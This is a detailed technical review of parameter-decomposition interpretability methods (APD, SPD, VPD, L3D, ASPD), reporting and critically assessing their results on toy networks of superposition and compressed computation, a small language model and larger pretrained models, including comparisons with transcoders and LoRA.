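Méloux and colleagues point out that scientists sometimes work without a unique explanation. Classical mechanics has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. On this pragmatic view, an explanation only needs to predict what a network does and how it responds to changes. Barez and colleagues list the relation between interpretation and truth among the field's open problems.

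The comparison with mechanics works only if the competing explanations make the same predictions in every case that matters. Splits of the identity matrix with different values of a give the same predictions for every ablation on inputs of the form (t, 0), but not on the input (0, 1), where removing the first piece leaves (−a, 1). If the data cannot determine a, the only safe claims are those that hold for every value of a, such as that the two pieces together return the input unchanged.

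## Tests on toy networks with known mechanisms

No theorem guarantees that APD or SPD will find the right parts of a network, so their developers tested both methods on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. They trained a network on a task made up of separate pieces, split its weights, and compared the result with the parts they expected. Success shows that a method can find a sparse decomposition where one exists, but not that a trained language model has one. The tests are also easier than real use, because researchers who know the answer can adjust the settings until the method finds it.

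### The toy model of superposition

The simplest test uses the network of Elhage and colleagues, which squeezes its inputs into fewer dimensions and then recovers them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one input. Braun and colleagues trained one network to store five inputs in two dimensions and another to store 40 inputs in ten dimensions. Each input was nonzero 5% of the time.

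The expected decomposition had one mechanism for each column of the weight matrix W. If the smaller network's W has columns w₁ to w₅, the third mechanism is the matrix (0, 0, w₃, 0, 0). These matrices have rank one and add up to W. When only the third input is active, the third matrix alone gives almost the same output as W. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, cannot find these five mechanisms because it splits a rank-two matrix like W into at most two pieces.

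Two scores measure success. MMCS here compares each column of W with the most similar column among the components, so a score of 1 means that every direction is right. The length ratio divides the length of the matching column by the length of the true one. The later SPD paper by Bushnaq and colleagues reports the same scores, and adds two harder networks with an identity matrix between the squeezing and the recovery:

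| Network | APD, MMCS | APD, length ratio | SPD, MMCS | SPD, length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity matrix | Failed | Failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity matrix | Failed | Failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD found the directions almost exactly, but its columns were about 11% too short in the smaller network and 7% too short in the larger one. The components still added up to W, so the rest must have been in other components. Braun and colleagues suspect that each component had learned a little of the others' mechanisms to reproduce interference between the inputs. SPD, which has no simplicity penalty, gave columns of nearly full length.

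The smaller network was harder to decompose with APD, probably because interference is strong in two dimensions. Training was brittle and worked only after the researchers computed attributions from the network built out of the components instead of from the original network. The same change did not help in other experiments.

The identity matrix tests whether SPD keeps splitting a linear map, as a transcoder can. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for each matrix of the smaller network. It used five for W and two for the identity matrix, and shrank the rest to almost nothing. Two is the fewest that can add up to the identity matrix, which has rank two, so this result supports the claim that SPD does not split a linear map without limit. However, the test checks only the number of subcomponents and their sum, so two runs could both pass with different pairs.

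### More functions than neurons

The second test, the *compressed-computation model*, has 100 inputs. Each input is zero 99% of the time and otherwise takes a value between −1 and 1. For each input xᵢ, the network should output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). A fixed random matrix maps each input to its own direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, and the transpose of that matrix maps the stream to the outputs. The residual stream already carries xᵢ, so the single MLP has to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons.

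A naive solution would give 50 of the functions one neuron each and ignore the other 50. The trained network reached a lower loss than this solution would, treated all inputs about equally and used several neurons for each. Braun and colleagues therefore expected 100 mechanisms that share neurons. A third test uses a cross-layer model, which has the same task but 25 neurons in each of two MLPs, so each mechanism should span both layers.

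Braun and colleagues compared the components with the original network by calculating how much each neuron contributes to each function. For function i, they multiplied the strength of the neuron's connection from input i by the strength of its connection to output i. Given 130 components, APD found one for each of the 100 functions, and each of these used largely the same neurons as the original network did for that function.

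They then removed a random half of the components. The error rose a lot when the removed half included components for the active inputs, and usually only slightly when it didn't. This directly tests whether idle components can be removed together, though only in random combinations. The test also exposed a fault in some components, which performed part of a second function, so removing them raised the error whenever the input for that function was active.

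Much of the trouble came from k, the average number of components that APD keeps active at a time. One input is active at a time on average, but the number varies. With k = 1, the natural choice, some batches have more active inputs than active components, which rewards APD for putting two functions into one component. Braun and colleagues therefore set k to 1.28, so that this would almost never happen, but APD then spread some functions over several components. Lowering k to 1 reduced the spreading but produced more components that each performed two functions in full. Limiting the components to rank one in each layer largely fixed both problems, which fits SPD's later use of rank-one pieces.

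In the cross-layer model, APD again found components that used the right neurons, now in both layers, but more of them performed two functions. APD did worse on a network that Braun and colleagues wrote by hand. That network approximates four trigonometric curves, each with its own ten neurons, and extra inputs switch the curves on and off. Small changes in APD's settings led to very different results. Even in the published example, which the researchers describe as cherry-picked from many runs, APD put some weights in the wrong component.

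APD's results depended heavily on the weights of the loss terms, somewhat less on k, and only a little on the learning rate, the batch size and the length of training. Bushnaq and colleagues later judged that APD had recovered the known mechanisms only within a very narrow range of settings. The results were somewhat less sensitive to the choice of settings in larger toy networks, which gave Braun and colleagues some hope that the problem would lessen as networks grew.

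### Where SPD gave a different answer

On the compressed-computation model, SPD, like APD, split W_in, the matrix that feeds the neurons, into one subcomponent for each of the 100 inputs. Their neuron contributions matched the original network's much more closely than APD's had. SPD could not have found more than 100, because the researchers gave it only 100 subcomponents for this matrix. The two-layer version is better evidence for that count, because SPD had 400 available for each matrix and still found 100.

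The two methods decomposed W_out, the matrix that maps the neurons' outputs back to the residual stream, differently. APD split it into 100 parts, roughly one per input. SPD found 50 subcomponents, many of which were important whichever input was active, so Bushnaq and colleagues treat them as one component of rank 50. They consider APD's result a mistake caused by a poor choice of k.

There is a geometric reason to prefer SPD's answer. When a subcomponent is idle, its read direction has to be perpendicular to the activations. W_in reads from 1,000 dimensions, which is enough for 100 read directions to each respond to a single input. W_out reads from only 50 neurons, and a direction in 50 dimensions can be perpendicular to at most 49 independent vectors, so in general it cannot be perpendicular to all the activations that the 99 other inputs produce.

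Still, the disagreement weakens the claim that the right answer was known in advance. Bushnaq and colleagues write that they were at first unsure whether W_out contained one mechanism or 100, and that they settled the question using SPD's result. For this matrix, then, they judged SPD against an answer that came from SPD itself. That answer also depended on the weight of the importance penalty. When the weight was too high, SPD split W_out into about 100 pieces as well, although the importances then fell far below 1 and reconstruction became poor. When the weight was too low, several subcomponents of W_in were important for the same input.

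SPD needed less tuning than APD, but the researchers still chose this weight separately for different networks. It was 0.003 for the smallest network and 0.000005 for the largest, but these values are not directly comparable because the researchers also changed the exponent p.

The largest network was a harder version of the cross-layer model, with 102 inputs and 51 neurons spread over three layers. APD had worked poorly on networks deeper than two layers. SPD found 102 subcomponents for the input matrices, with each function's neurons spread over all three layers, and a single component of rank 51 for the output matrices. In the two-layer model, the subcomponents' neuron contributions were systematically a little too large, and Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain why.

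Bushnaq and colleagues found that SPD gave the same decomposition with different seeds on the basic toy model of superposition. On the two- and three-layer models, the results were sensitive to the seed, possibly because some starting points were unfavourable. They do not report how many units recurred across seeds. The instability is notable because these networks have only about a hundred inputs and, supposedly, one intended decomposition. Some runs may have failed, which a higher loss would reveal, or several decompositions may have been about equally good.

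### Finding directions from gradients

*Local loss landscape decomposition* (L3D) is a method for finding structure in weight space without splitting the weights themselves. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) introduced it in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. L3D is separate from APD and SPD, but two of the three researchers also developed those methods.

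A training step takes an input x and a second, randomly chosen input x′. It measures the difference D between the network's outputs on the two and computes the gradient

g = ∇_W D(f(x, W), f(x′))

with the second output held fixed. The gradient describes how small changes to the weights would move the first output towards the second or away from it. L3D then tries to rebuild g from a few directions in weight space:

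ĝ = Σ_c (a_c · g) v_c

The sum includes only the directions with the largest values of |a_c · g|. Training adjusts the vectors a_c and v_c to minimise ‖g − ĝ‖/‖g‖, the share of the gradient left unexplained. If separate mechanisms handle separate inputs, a few directions should be enough to reconstruct each gradient. L3D does not guarantee parameter-faithfulness, because the directions do not have to add up to the network's weights and a direction and its opposite are treated as equivalent.

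On the toy model of superposition with five inputs, L3D found one direction for each input, nearly parallel to the true one. It left 19% of the gradient unexplained, mainly because inputs interfered with each other when several were active. A second network had to compress ten inputs into five dimensions and then output fixed linear combinations of them, so its mechanisms necessarily share weights. L3D again found one direction per input, with an error of 6.4%. The coefficients that Chrisman and colleagues read from these directions correlated closely with the true ones (r² = 0.92).

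The third network had 30 inputs in six groups of five, and the inputs in each group were always active together. Given eight directions, L3D used one for each group and left two unused. Without the spare directions, training often got stuck. Each mechanism should have had rank five, but rank-one directions explained the gradients nearly as well, so L3D found the groups but not the rank of their mechanisms.

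The last network squared each of five inputs, using four hidden layers of ten neurons. With five directions, L3D found one for each input but left 32% of the gradient unexplained. Part of this error came from the settings, which allowed an average of only half a direction per input. With three directions, L3D represented three of the five squares. The number of directions, like k in APD, therefore has to be chosen in advance and be about right, or at least not too small.

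Chrisman and colleagues also changed the weights along single directions. In the toy model of superposition, a large enough change switched off the computation for one input. In the squaring network, the change mainly affected the intended output, though large changes also affected others, as expected of a method based on gradients.

### Whether the right answer was known

*Computation in superposition* means relying on sparse inputs to compute more nonlinear functions than there are neurons. The compressed-computation model was meant to be an example, but Braun and colleagues already suspected that its solution might not depend on sparsity as much as it should, so they gave it a separate name.

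Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that the network's low loss has another source. The random directions that carry the inputs are only almost perpendicular, so the inputs interfere with one another. If E is the matrix that embeds the inputs, the residual stream delivers EᵀEx instead of x. To reach the target x + ReLU(x), the MLP has to supply

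ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − EᵀE

The matrix M mixes the inputs, so the MLP must correct this mixing as well as compute the ReLU functions. The entries of M are small, typically about 0.03, because that is the usual cosine similarity of two random directions in 1,000 dimensions.

Bhagat and colleagues compared the trained networks' loss with that of the naive solution, which ignores half of the functions. An ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so the naive loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. With M set to zero, trained networks did no better than this on sparse inputs. The loss fell as the researchers increased the size of M's entries, and Shi and colleagues reported that the advantage was greatest near 0.03. A network trained with mixing lost its advantage as soon as training continued without mixing. The neurons also read and wrote mostly within the 50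 directions that M favours most.

These results make it unlikely that the network beats the naive solution by computing 100 functions in superposition, but they do not fully explain what it does instead. Bhagat and colleagues built weights from M alone that also beat the naive solution's loss, but these weights did not match the trained network's loss.

SPD's subcomponents still closely match the original weights, since that match does not depend on what the weights are for. But there is much less reason to expect 100 separate mechanisms. W_in can be split by input whatever the neurons compute, because the inputs are sparse and have 100 independent directions. Finding 100 subcomponents therefore shows that all 100 inputs affect the neurons, but not that the network computes 100 separate functions. The same doubt applies to the cross-layer models, which have the same task and the same kind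 of embedding. It does not apply to the toy model of superposition, where the expected mechanisms can be read directly from the columns of W.

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) built a better test network by removing the residual connection, so that M is zero, and training on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. (Heimersheim also worked on APD and on the critique by Bhagat and colleagues.) The fourth power penalizes large errors more heavily, so leaving half of the functions unlearned raises the loss more. The network still learned only half of the 100 functions when trained on the squared error, but with the fourth power it learned all of them about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than the naive solution's. Training the network from ten different seeds gave the same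 even spread of errors, though this result concerns the network itself, not repeat runs of a decomposition.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out most of the mechanism. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, which acts as a codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output matrix identifies the input from the set of active neurons. When the researchers moved one input's activation values onto the neurons of another codeword of the same length, the strongest output always matched the new codeword. A network rebuilt from the codewords and three numbers had a loss only 1.13 times that of the trained network.

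They plan to test APD and SPD on this network. The codewords give a much firmer account of what each neuron does than existed for the original model, but they do not directly determine how many parts W_out should have. With 100 overlapping codewords on 50 neurons, the question on which APD and SPD disagreed comes up again.

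## Tests on a small language model

Nobody knows in advance which mechanisms a trained language model contains, so researchers have to judge a decomposition indirectly. They can check how well the important parts reproduce the model's output, how much harm removing the rest does, whether people can make sense of the parts, and whether editing one has the expected effect. Bushnaq and colleagues ran all of these tests on VPD, using a small language model they had trained themselves.

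The model has four layers and 67 million parameters and was trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. VPD split the 24 weight matrices in the attention layers and MLPs, but not the matrices that convert tokens into vectors and back. Earlier work had applied SPD only to parts of language models.

### The size of the decomposition

VPD used 9,972 of its 38,912 available subcomponents, counting a subcomponent as used if its average causal importance was above one in a million. At a typical token, about 205 subcomponents (2.1% of those used) have a causal importance above zero. That is eight or nine per matrix, although each matrix can have a rank of up to 768.

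In the second layer, the matrix that produces attention queries has only 15 subcomponents in use. The rest of the matrix is in the delta component and in subcomponents that almost never count as important. The cut-off for this count excludes any mechanism that matters on only one token in two million.

The decomposition took a lot of computation for such a small model. It was trained on 13 billion tokens of text, a quarter of the amount used to train the model. But the network that predicts causal importance is so much larger than the model that training this network alone took, by a rough estimate, twice as much computation as training the model.

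### How much of the model's performance remains

The original model has a cross-entropy loss of 2.71 on new text. The loss of the decomposed model depends on which subcomponents are kept. All the versions below leave out the delta component:

| Version | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
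| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The decomposed model looks much worse in the last column than it does in the losses. The column gives the share of the original model's training computation that had been spent when its loss matched the decomposed model's. Loss falls quickly at the start of training and slowly later, so a small difference in loss can correspond to most of the training. A loss of 2.94 is only about 8% higher than 2.71, but the original model reached it after 11.8% of its training.

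Few other methods have a published figure for comparison. A TopK SAE with 16 million latents recovered 10% when it replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4. VPD's masked versions recover 8–27% with every layer decomposed, but the model is far smaller. Bushnaq and colleagues also caution that the comparison assumes both models were trained with similar efficiency.

The table also shows that the subcomponents labelled unimportant still lower the loss collectively. The loss is 2.72 with all subcomponents and 2.94 with only those whose importance is above zero. Random masks give a loss between these two values because they keep, on average, half of each unimportant subcomponent.

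Training directly on the last four versions would easily improve their figures. Bushnaq and colleagues decided against this because a decomposition can do well on such a test without capturing more of the model's computation, as their lookup table does.

### What happens under harmful masks

The harder test is the search for harmful masks. It used one set of masks for a batch of 128 texts, and measured the KL divergence between the original and the masked model's predictions:

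| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For scale, Bushnaq and colleagues report that setting all the weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67. A model that assigned every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of roughly 8. After 160 steps, the masked model is much worse than that, even though the search can fully remove only subcomponents with a predicted importance of zero.

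The decomposition therefore does not meet VPD's own strict condition. Subcomponents with low importance can be removed in random combinations, and in those that a short search finds, but not in every combination. Deleting a set of subcomponents labelled "unimportant" may still change this model's behaviour.

The cause isn't clear from this result. Some importances may be too low, some subcomponents may be artifacts of the decomposition that cancel one another out, or many small interference effects may be adding up. Because the same masks did damage across 128 texts, noise specific to a single text is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, but they suspect much more robustness than this is achievable. They also describe their search as relatively primitive, so a better one might find masks that do even more damage.

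Training with an adversary helped. When the unimportant subcomponents were almost entirely removed, the loss was much lower than in an otherwise identical run without an adversary.

Harmful masks can also reveal dependencies that gentler tests miss. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues explained this prediction with 158 subcomponents. Ablating the second layer's attention output at "v" in the original model lowers the probability to 0.015. When they made the same ablation in the explanation and used the importances as masks, the probability stayed at about 1, as if that layer were irrelevant. With harmful masks, it fell to 0.021. Part of that fall may not be due to the ablation, because harmful masks tend to lower the probability even without it.

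### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLPs at once. With a similar number of active units, VPD raised the loss less than locally trained transcoders. It isn't obvious how to count the units, because a cross-layer latent can write to several layers, while VPD uses subcomponents from two matrices for each MLP. The researchers therefore compared the methods by active units per matrix or transcoder, active units per MLP output, and active parameters, and VPD did better on all three measures.

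The comparison favours VPD, however. VPD trains on the model's final output, which the test also measures, and locally trained transcoders do not. VPD also trained on 13 billion tokens of text, compared with 500 million for the transcoders.

Bushnaq and colleagues removed the first of these advantages by training transcoders end-to-end with the same KL loss as VPD. This can be done in two ways when several MLPs are replaced together. Each transcoder can read clean inputs, meaning the activations of the original model, or it can read activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. A transcoder that had learned what its MLP does should work about equally well either way. The table gives the rise in loss:

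| | Tested on clean inputs | Tested on inputs with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders worked well only on the kind of input they had trained on. Suppose, for example, that the first transcoder's output is always 0.1 too high. A second transcoder trained on that output can learn to subtract 0.1, so the two together give the right answer. But on clean inputs the second one still subtracts 0.1 and gives the wrong answer, so it doesn't compute what its MLP computes.

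A third group of transcoders was trained with only one MLP replaced at a time, so they could not learn such corrections. They raised the loss by only 0.13–0.19 when tested one at a time, but by 0.56–0.99 when all four were in place and their errors accumulated.

VPD performed about equally well in every test, but it did worse than the alternative in some of the matched comparisons. On clean inputs, transcoders trained for that setting raised the loss by 0.23 with 16 active latents, while VPD raised it by 0.42. Bushnaq and colleagues see this as an expected result of VPD's faithfulness, since a method that can compensate for errors will score better wherever its corrections apply. That is plausible, but the higher loss could also mean that VPD leaves out some of the computation.

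VPD may be stable for two reasons. A masked VPD model keeps the original architecture and builds its matrices from pieces of the original weights, which leaves less room for a different computation. VPD also masks a random selection of matrices at each training step, which exposes the later layers to both clean and altered activations. Transcoders trained on a mixture of inputs might become more stable too, but the comparison didn't include any. The test is good evidence against these end-to-end transcoders, but weaker evidence that only a decomposition of the weights can avoid the problem.

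### Whether people can make sense of the subcomponents

Bushnaq and colleagues measured interpretability with *intruder detection*. A language model is given several texts that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. A high score means the texts that activate the unit have something recognisable in common.

VPD scored about as well as locally trained transcoders and better than end-to-end ones, but only when subcomponents with an importance of 0.1 or less were counted as inactive. Without this cut-off, VPD's score was much lower. The cut-off seems reasonable because ignoring the smaller importances raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

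Many subcomponents have a clear theme. One in the second attention layer is important on "and", "or", "but" and "&", and another on words for positions in time and space, such as "December" and "South". Others are mixed, such as one that helps carry the gender of "princess" to the next word but also responds to unrelated texts, many of them scientific. A language model wrote short labels for the subcomponents from example texts, but the researchers found that several labels missed part of what a subcomponent does.

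A subcomponent can also respond strongly without being important. One query subcomponent responds to most forms of "to be" and to similar verbs such as "seems", but it is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, because a query affects attention only if an earlier token has a matching key. Labelling this subcomponent a verb detector based on its responses alone would miss that it matters mainly in phrases such as "there is" and "it seems".

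Explanations of similar inputs share many of their subcomponents. Of the 150 that account for "her" in "The princess lost her crown", 95 also appear at the same positions in the explanation of "his" in "The prince lost his crown", but the ones that carry femaleness do not. Six subcomponents are enough to predict "his" for the prince, and running the model on the princess sentence with only these six also gives "his". This suggests that the male pronoun is the model's default, although the predictions from these six fail under harmful masks.

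### An attention behaviour spread over several heads

Each attention layer in this model has six *heads* that work in parallel. Each head computes a query vector from the current token and compares it with key vectors computed from that token and each earlier one. The better a token's key matches the query, the more information the head copies from that token. Researchers usually treat each head as a unit. For instance, one head in the second layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so they would call it a previous-token head. But other heads in the same layer also attend to the previous token, so these heads may all be part of one mechanism.

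VPD can address this because it splits the query and key matrices of all six heads together. Within one head, the score that the current token t gives to an earlier token s is a sum over pairs of subcomponents, one from each matrix:

score = Σ_c,c′ (v_c · x_t) (u_c · R_τ u_c′) (v_c′ · x_s)

Here x_t and x_s are the activations at the two tokens. Subcomponent c belongs to the query matrix and c′ to the key matrix, and u_c and u_c′ are the parts of their write directions that belong to this head. R_τ is a fixed rotation that depends on the distance τ between the tokens. The first and last factors depend on the text, but the middle one can be calculated from the weights for any distance. If the first and last factors are 2 and 3, and the middle factor is 0.5 at distance 1 and −0.1 at distance 20, the pair adds 3 to the score of the previous token and subtracts 0.6 from the score of the token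 20 positions back.

In the second layer, the query and key subcomponents with the largest weights form a pair that behaves much like this. They are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. In several heads, their middle factor is strongly positive at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues then tested the pair by ablation. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect on this attention. When they removed only the pair's contribution to the scores, attention to recent tokens collapsed in all the heads where it had been moderate or strong.

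The ablations show that several heads depend on a single shared direction for this behaviour. They are the main evidence because a query subcomponent can write to all six heads by construction, so finding some of its weight in each head would prove little. A researcher studying one head at a time would probably describe the shared direction as several separate mechanisms.

The heads might share this behaviour because each can copy only part of the information at a token. A head reads at most 128 of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions the heads read and found about as much overlap as between random matrices, or slightly less. This suggests the heads mostly copy different information from the same token, but the differences from the random baseline were small.

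The query subcomponent also works with a second key subcomponent, which is important mainly on punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at different distances in different heads. Because the two produce this behaviour jointly, a description of the query subcomponent alone would leave out what the attention is directed to.

### Editing one subcomponent

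If a subcomponent is a real part of the model's computation, changing it should change the model's behavior in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". Replacing tokens wouldn't work because colons and semicolons have many other uses. They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon and little else, and edited one of them.

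The edit keeps the read direction v and replaces the write direction u with −αô, where ô is the direction that raises the probability of the token "o" and α sets the strength. The minus sign is needed because this subcomponent's reading v · a is negative on emoticons. For example, with α = 3 and a reading of −4, the edited subcomponent adds 12ô to the residual stream.

As a comparison, the researchers used LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that adds a small trainable matrix of low rank to a frozen weight matrix. They trained LoRAs on the same MLP matrix, using either 10 or 947 examples, to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon and to leave other predictions unchanged. They then compared how much each method changed the predictions on other tokens for a given probability of "o":

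| | Side effects on the 20 tokens before and after | Side effects on text in general |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA with 10 examples | Smaller than the manual edit's | Larger than the manual edit's |
| LoRA with 947 examples | Smaller than the manual edit's | Smaller than the manual edit's |

The manual edit worked without any training, but fine-tuning with enough examples did better, as Goodfire acknowledges in its summary. Bushnaq and colleagues also say that they hand-picked the task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents that dealt only with emoticons. Many other behaviours may not have such specialised subcomponents to edit.

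They measured success by averaging the probability of "o" over tokens where the edited subcomponent was active, so the test doesn't show what happens to emoticons that only the other five subcomponents handle. They also used the edited subcomponent to find training examples for the LoRAs, so the decomposition helped both methods. Finding such examples may be one of its more practical uses.

A later case study by one of VPD's developers, also from 2026, gives weaker evidence of the same kind. The developer tried to destroy the same model's ability to predict German while preserving its English, by training only the masks, or multipliers, of a few subcomponents.

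The first version used 16 subcomponents that a ranking had linked to German. It damaged English less than LoRA did when there was little German text to train on, but LoRA did better with more text. Both methods also usually harmed French, Spanish and Italian. This may be because most of the 16 subcomponents responded to foreign languages in general, according to their labels, and only one label mentioned German alone.

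Training only that subcomponent's multiplier, a single number, worked better. With about four German tokens, this reduced German predictions to the level of random guessing and raised the loss on English by less than 0.1. LoRA needed 32 tokens for the same result. Training the multiplier also left French and Spanish almost unharmed, though not Italian, and a closer look showed that the subcomponent was not purely German.

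The comparison of four tokens with 32 favours VPD, because the decomposition and its labels had already used much more German text. The training also penalised damage only to English, so LoRA might have damaged the other languages less if their text had been included. The tests did not compare VPD with an SAE.

The best multiplier in this study was negative, so it reversed the subcomponent's effect instead of removing it. VPD tests only multipliers between 0 and 1 during training, which does not rule out other effects from such a reversal.

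## Tests on larger pretrained models

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose a model with only four layers. Tests on larger models have mostly covered a few inputs or a single weight matrix, because decomposing a whole model takes so much computation.

### Two facts in GPT-2 small

Before VPD, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* applied SPD to GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, using only the sentences "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". GPT-2 small correctly predicts the last word of both.

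With so little data, a decomposition can take a shortcut by putting a few invented subcomponents in the last layer that write "golf" directly and marking nearly everything before them as unimportant. To discourage this, the researchers added losses computed with only a random selection of layers replaced at a time and the rest of the model left intact. A shortcut in one layer then can't depend on the other layers being replaced too.

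The decomposition had 96 active subcomponents. Two, in the first MLP, were active only on "obe" and "Bryant", and one was active only on "Woods". The researchers edited the original matrix so that it no longer acted along these subcomponents' read and write directions. This greatly lowered the probability of the correct sport and had little effect on 100 other facts. For Bryant, the edit worked best when it covered both names, perhaps because "Kobe" alone suggests basketball.

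The edited model still named Tiger Woods as the most famous athlete in golf, which the researchers take as a sign that they removed only the link from athlete to sport. But that prompt doesn't contain the word "Woods", so the model would hardly use a subcomponent that responds to "Woods" to answer it. Other questions about Woods would have been a better test. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that nobody tested this decomposition with harmful masks.

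### Decomposing only what a task needs

Two sentences also leave much of each subcomponent undetermined, because their activations cover only a few of the directions that a matrix can read. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, co-written by Sharkey, addresses this by training on target text and ordinary text together. On the target text, the subcomponents have to reproduce the output while an adversary removes any amount of the delta component. On ordinary text, the delta component stays fully on, and any subcomponent that is important there adds to the penalty. Training therefore moves mechanisms that aren't needed for the target text into the delta component.

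The largest test used a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. It targeted two common lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". The method found 248 subcomponents, and removing the ones specific to these lines stopped the model from producing the completions, while the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. In a decomposition trained without ordinary text, removing any of the subcomponents badly disrupted the model's predictions on other text.

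The researchers also swapped the write directions within two pairs of subcomponents. The model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", and most of its other predictions barely changed. This is stronger evidence than the ablations, because training never rewarded the decomposition for withstanding such a swap. However, the researchers acknowledge that short memorised phrases are an easy case.

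Targeted decomposition can also miss backup mechanisms. The researchers trained a toy network to copy a number in two separate ways, either of which was enough on its own. The decomposition left many of the redundant parts in the delta component. Someone using the method to erase a fact could therefore leave a working copy behind.

### How ASPD works

*Weights Read and Write Features* introduced activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD) in September 2026. ASPD uses the model's activations to help choose among the many ways of splitting a matrix into subcomponents. Ideally, each subcomponent would affect or depend on only a few features of the activations. Measuring this directly would mean testing every subcomponent against every feature, which is about 1.4 billion pairs for a matrix with 36,864 of each.

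ASPD avoids these tests by pairing each subcomponent with one latent. An encoder turns the residual stream at token t, written rₜ, into a sparse code s(rₜ), with 32 active latents per token on average. Each latent switches its own subcomponent on or off:

g_t,c = 1 if s_c(rₜ) > 0, and 0 otherwise

These values go into the reconstruction given earlier, ŷₜ = Σ_c g_t,c (v_c · xₜ) u_c, which should match the matrix's true output yₜ = Wxₜ for the input xₜ. A decoder d also has to rebuild the residual stream from the same code. Training minimises

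L_ASPD = L_internal + λ L_act

with

L_internal = (1/T) Σₜ ‖yₜ − ŷₜ‖²

L_act = (1/T) Σₜ ‖rₜ − d(s(rₜ))‖²

where T is the number of tokens. Suppose a latent has strength 3 on some token and its subcomponent's reading v_c · xₜ is 2. The decoder adds three times the latent's direction to its copy of the residual stream, and the subcomponent adds 2u_c to the copy of the matrix's output. The latent decides whether the subcomponent acts, but not how strongly.

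L_internal measures the error at the matrix itself, while VPD measures it at the end of the model. In a deep model, VPD's training signal therefore has to pass back through many layers.

### A transcoder as a parameter decomposition

A transcoder for a single matrix is a special case of this scheme in which there is no activation loss, the encoder reads the matrix's own input, and each latent's encoder direction is the same as its subcomponent's read direction. The subcomponent is then on exactly when v_c · xₜ is positive, so it contributes ReLU(v_c · xₜ) u_c, which is the transcoder's formula apart from the offsets.

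ASPD separates the two directions again, so that one determines when a subcomponent acts and the other determines what it reads. But neither method requires the subcomponents to add up to W. For example, the one-dimensional matrix W = 1 returns its input. A transcoder can reproduce it with two latents, one with v = 1 and u = 1 for positive inputs, and one with v = −1 and u = −1 for negative inputs. The output is correct for every input, but each latent corresponds to the weight uv = 1, so they add up to 2 instead of 1. Subtracting the first from W leaves 0, which removes the response to negative inputs as well as positive ones.

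### Results on three models

ASPD's developers compared it with this kind of transcoder, with VPD, and with a version of VPD that adds L_internal. They split one matrix in each of three models: an MLP input matrix at layer 0 of GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix at layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, and an attention output matrix at layer 17 of Qwen-3-8B. They trained every method on 2 billion tokens.

The table gives three measures. The intruder score again comes from the odd-one-out test, where guessing scores 0.20. Overlap is the average share of token types that two subcomponents have in common, and lower is better. For the meaning match, the researchers trained a separate SAE on the matrix's output and found the latent that each subcomponent affects most. A language model then judged whether the subcomponent and its latent respond to similar text. A score of zero means they match no better than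 random pairs.

| Measure | Model | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD | VPD with local loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder score | GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| | Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Overlap | GPT-2 small | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| | Qwen-3-8B | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
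| Meaning match | GPT-2 small | 1.02 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
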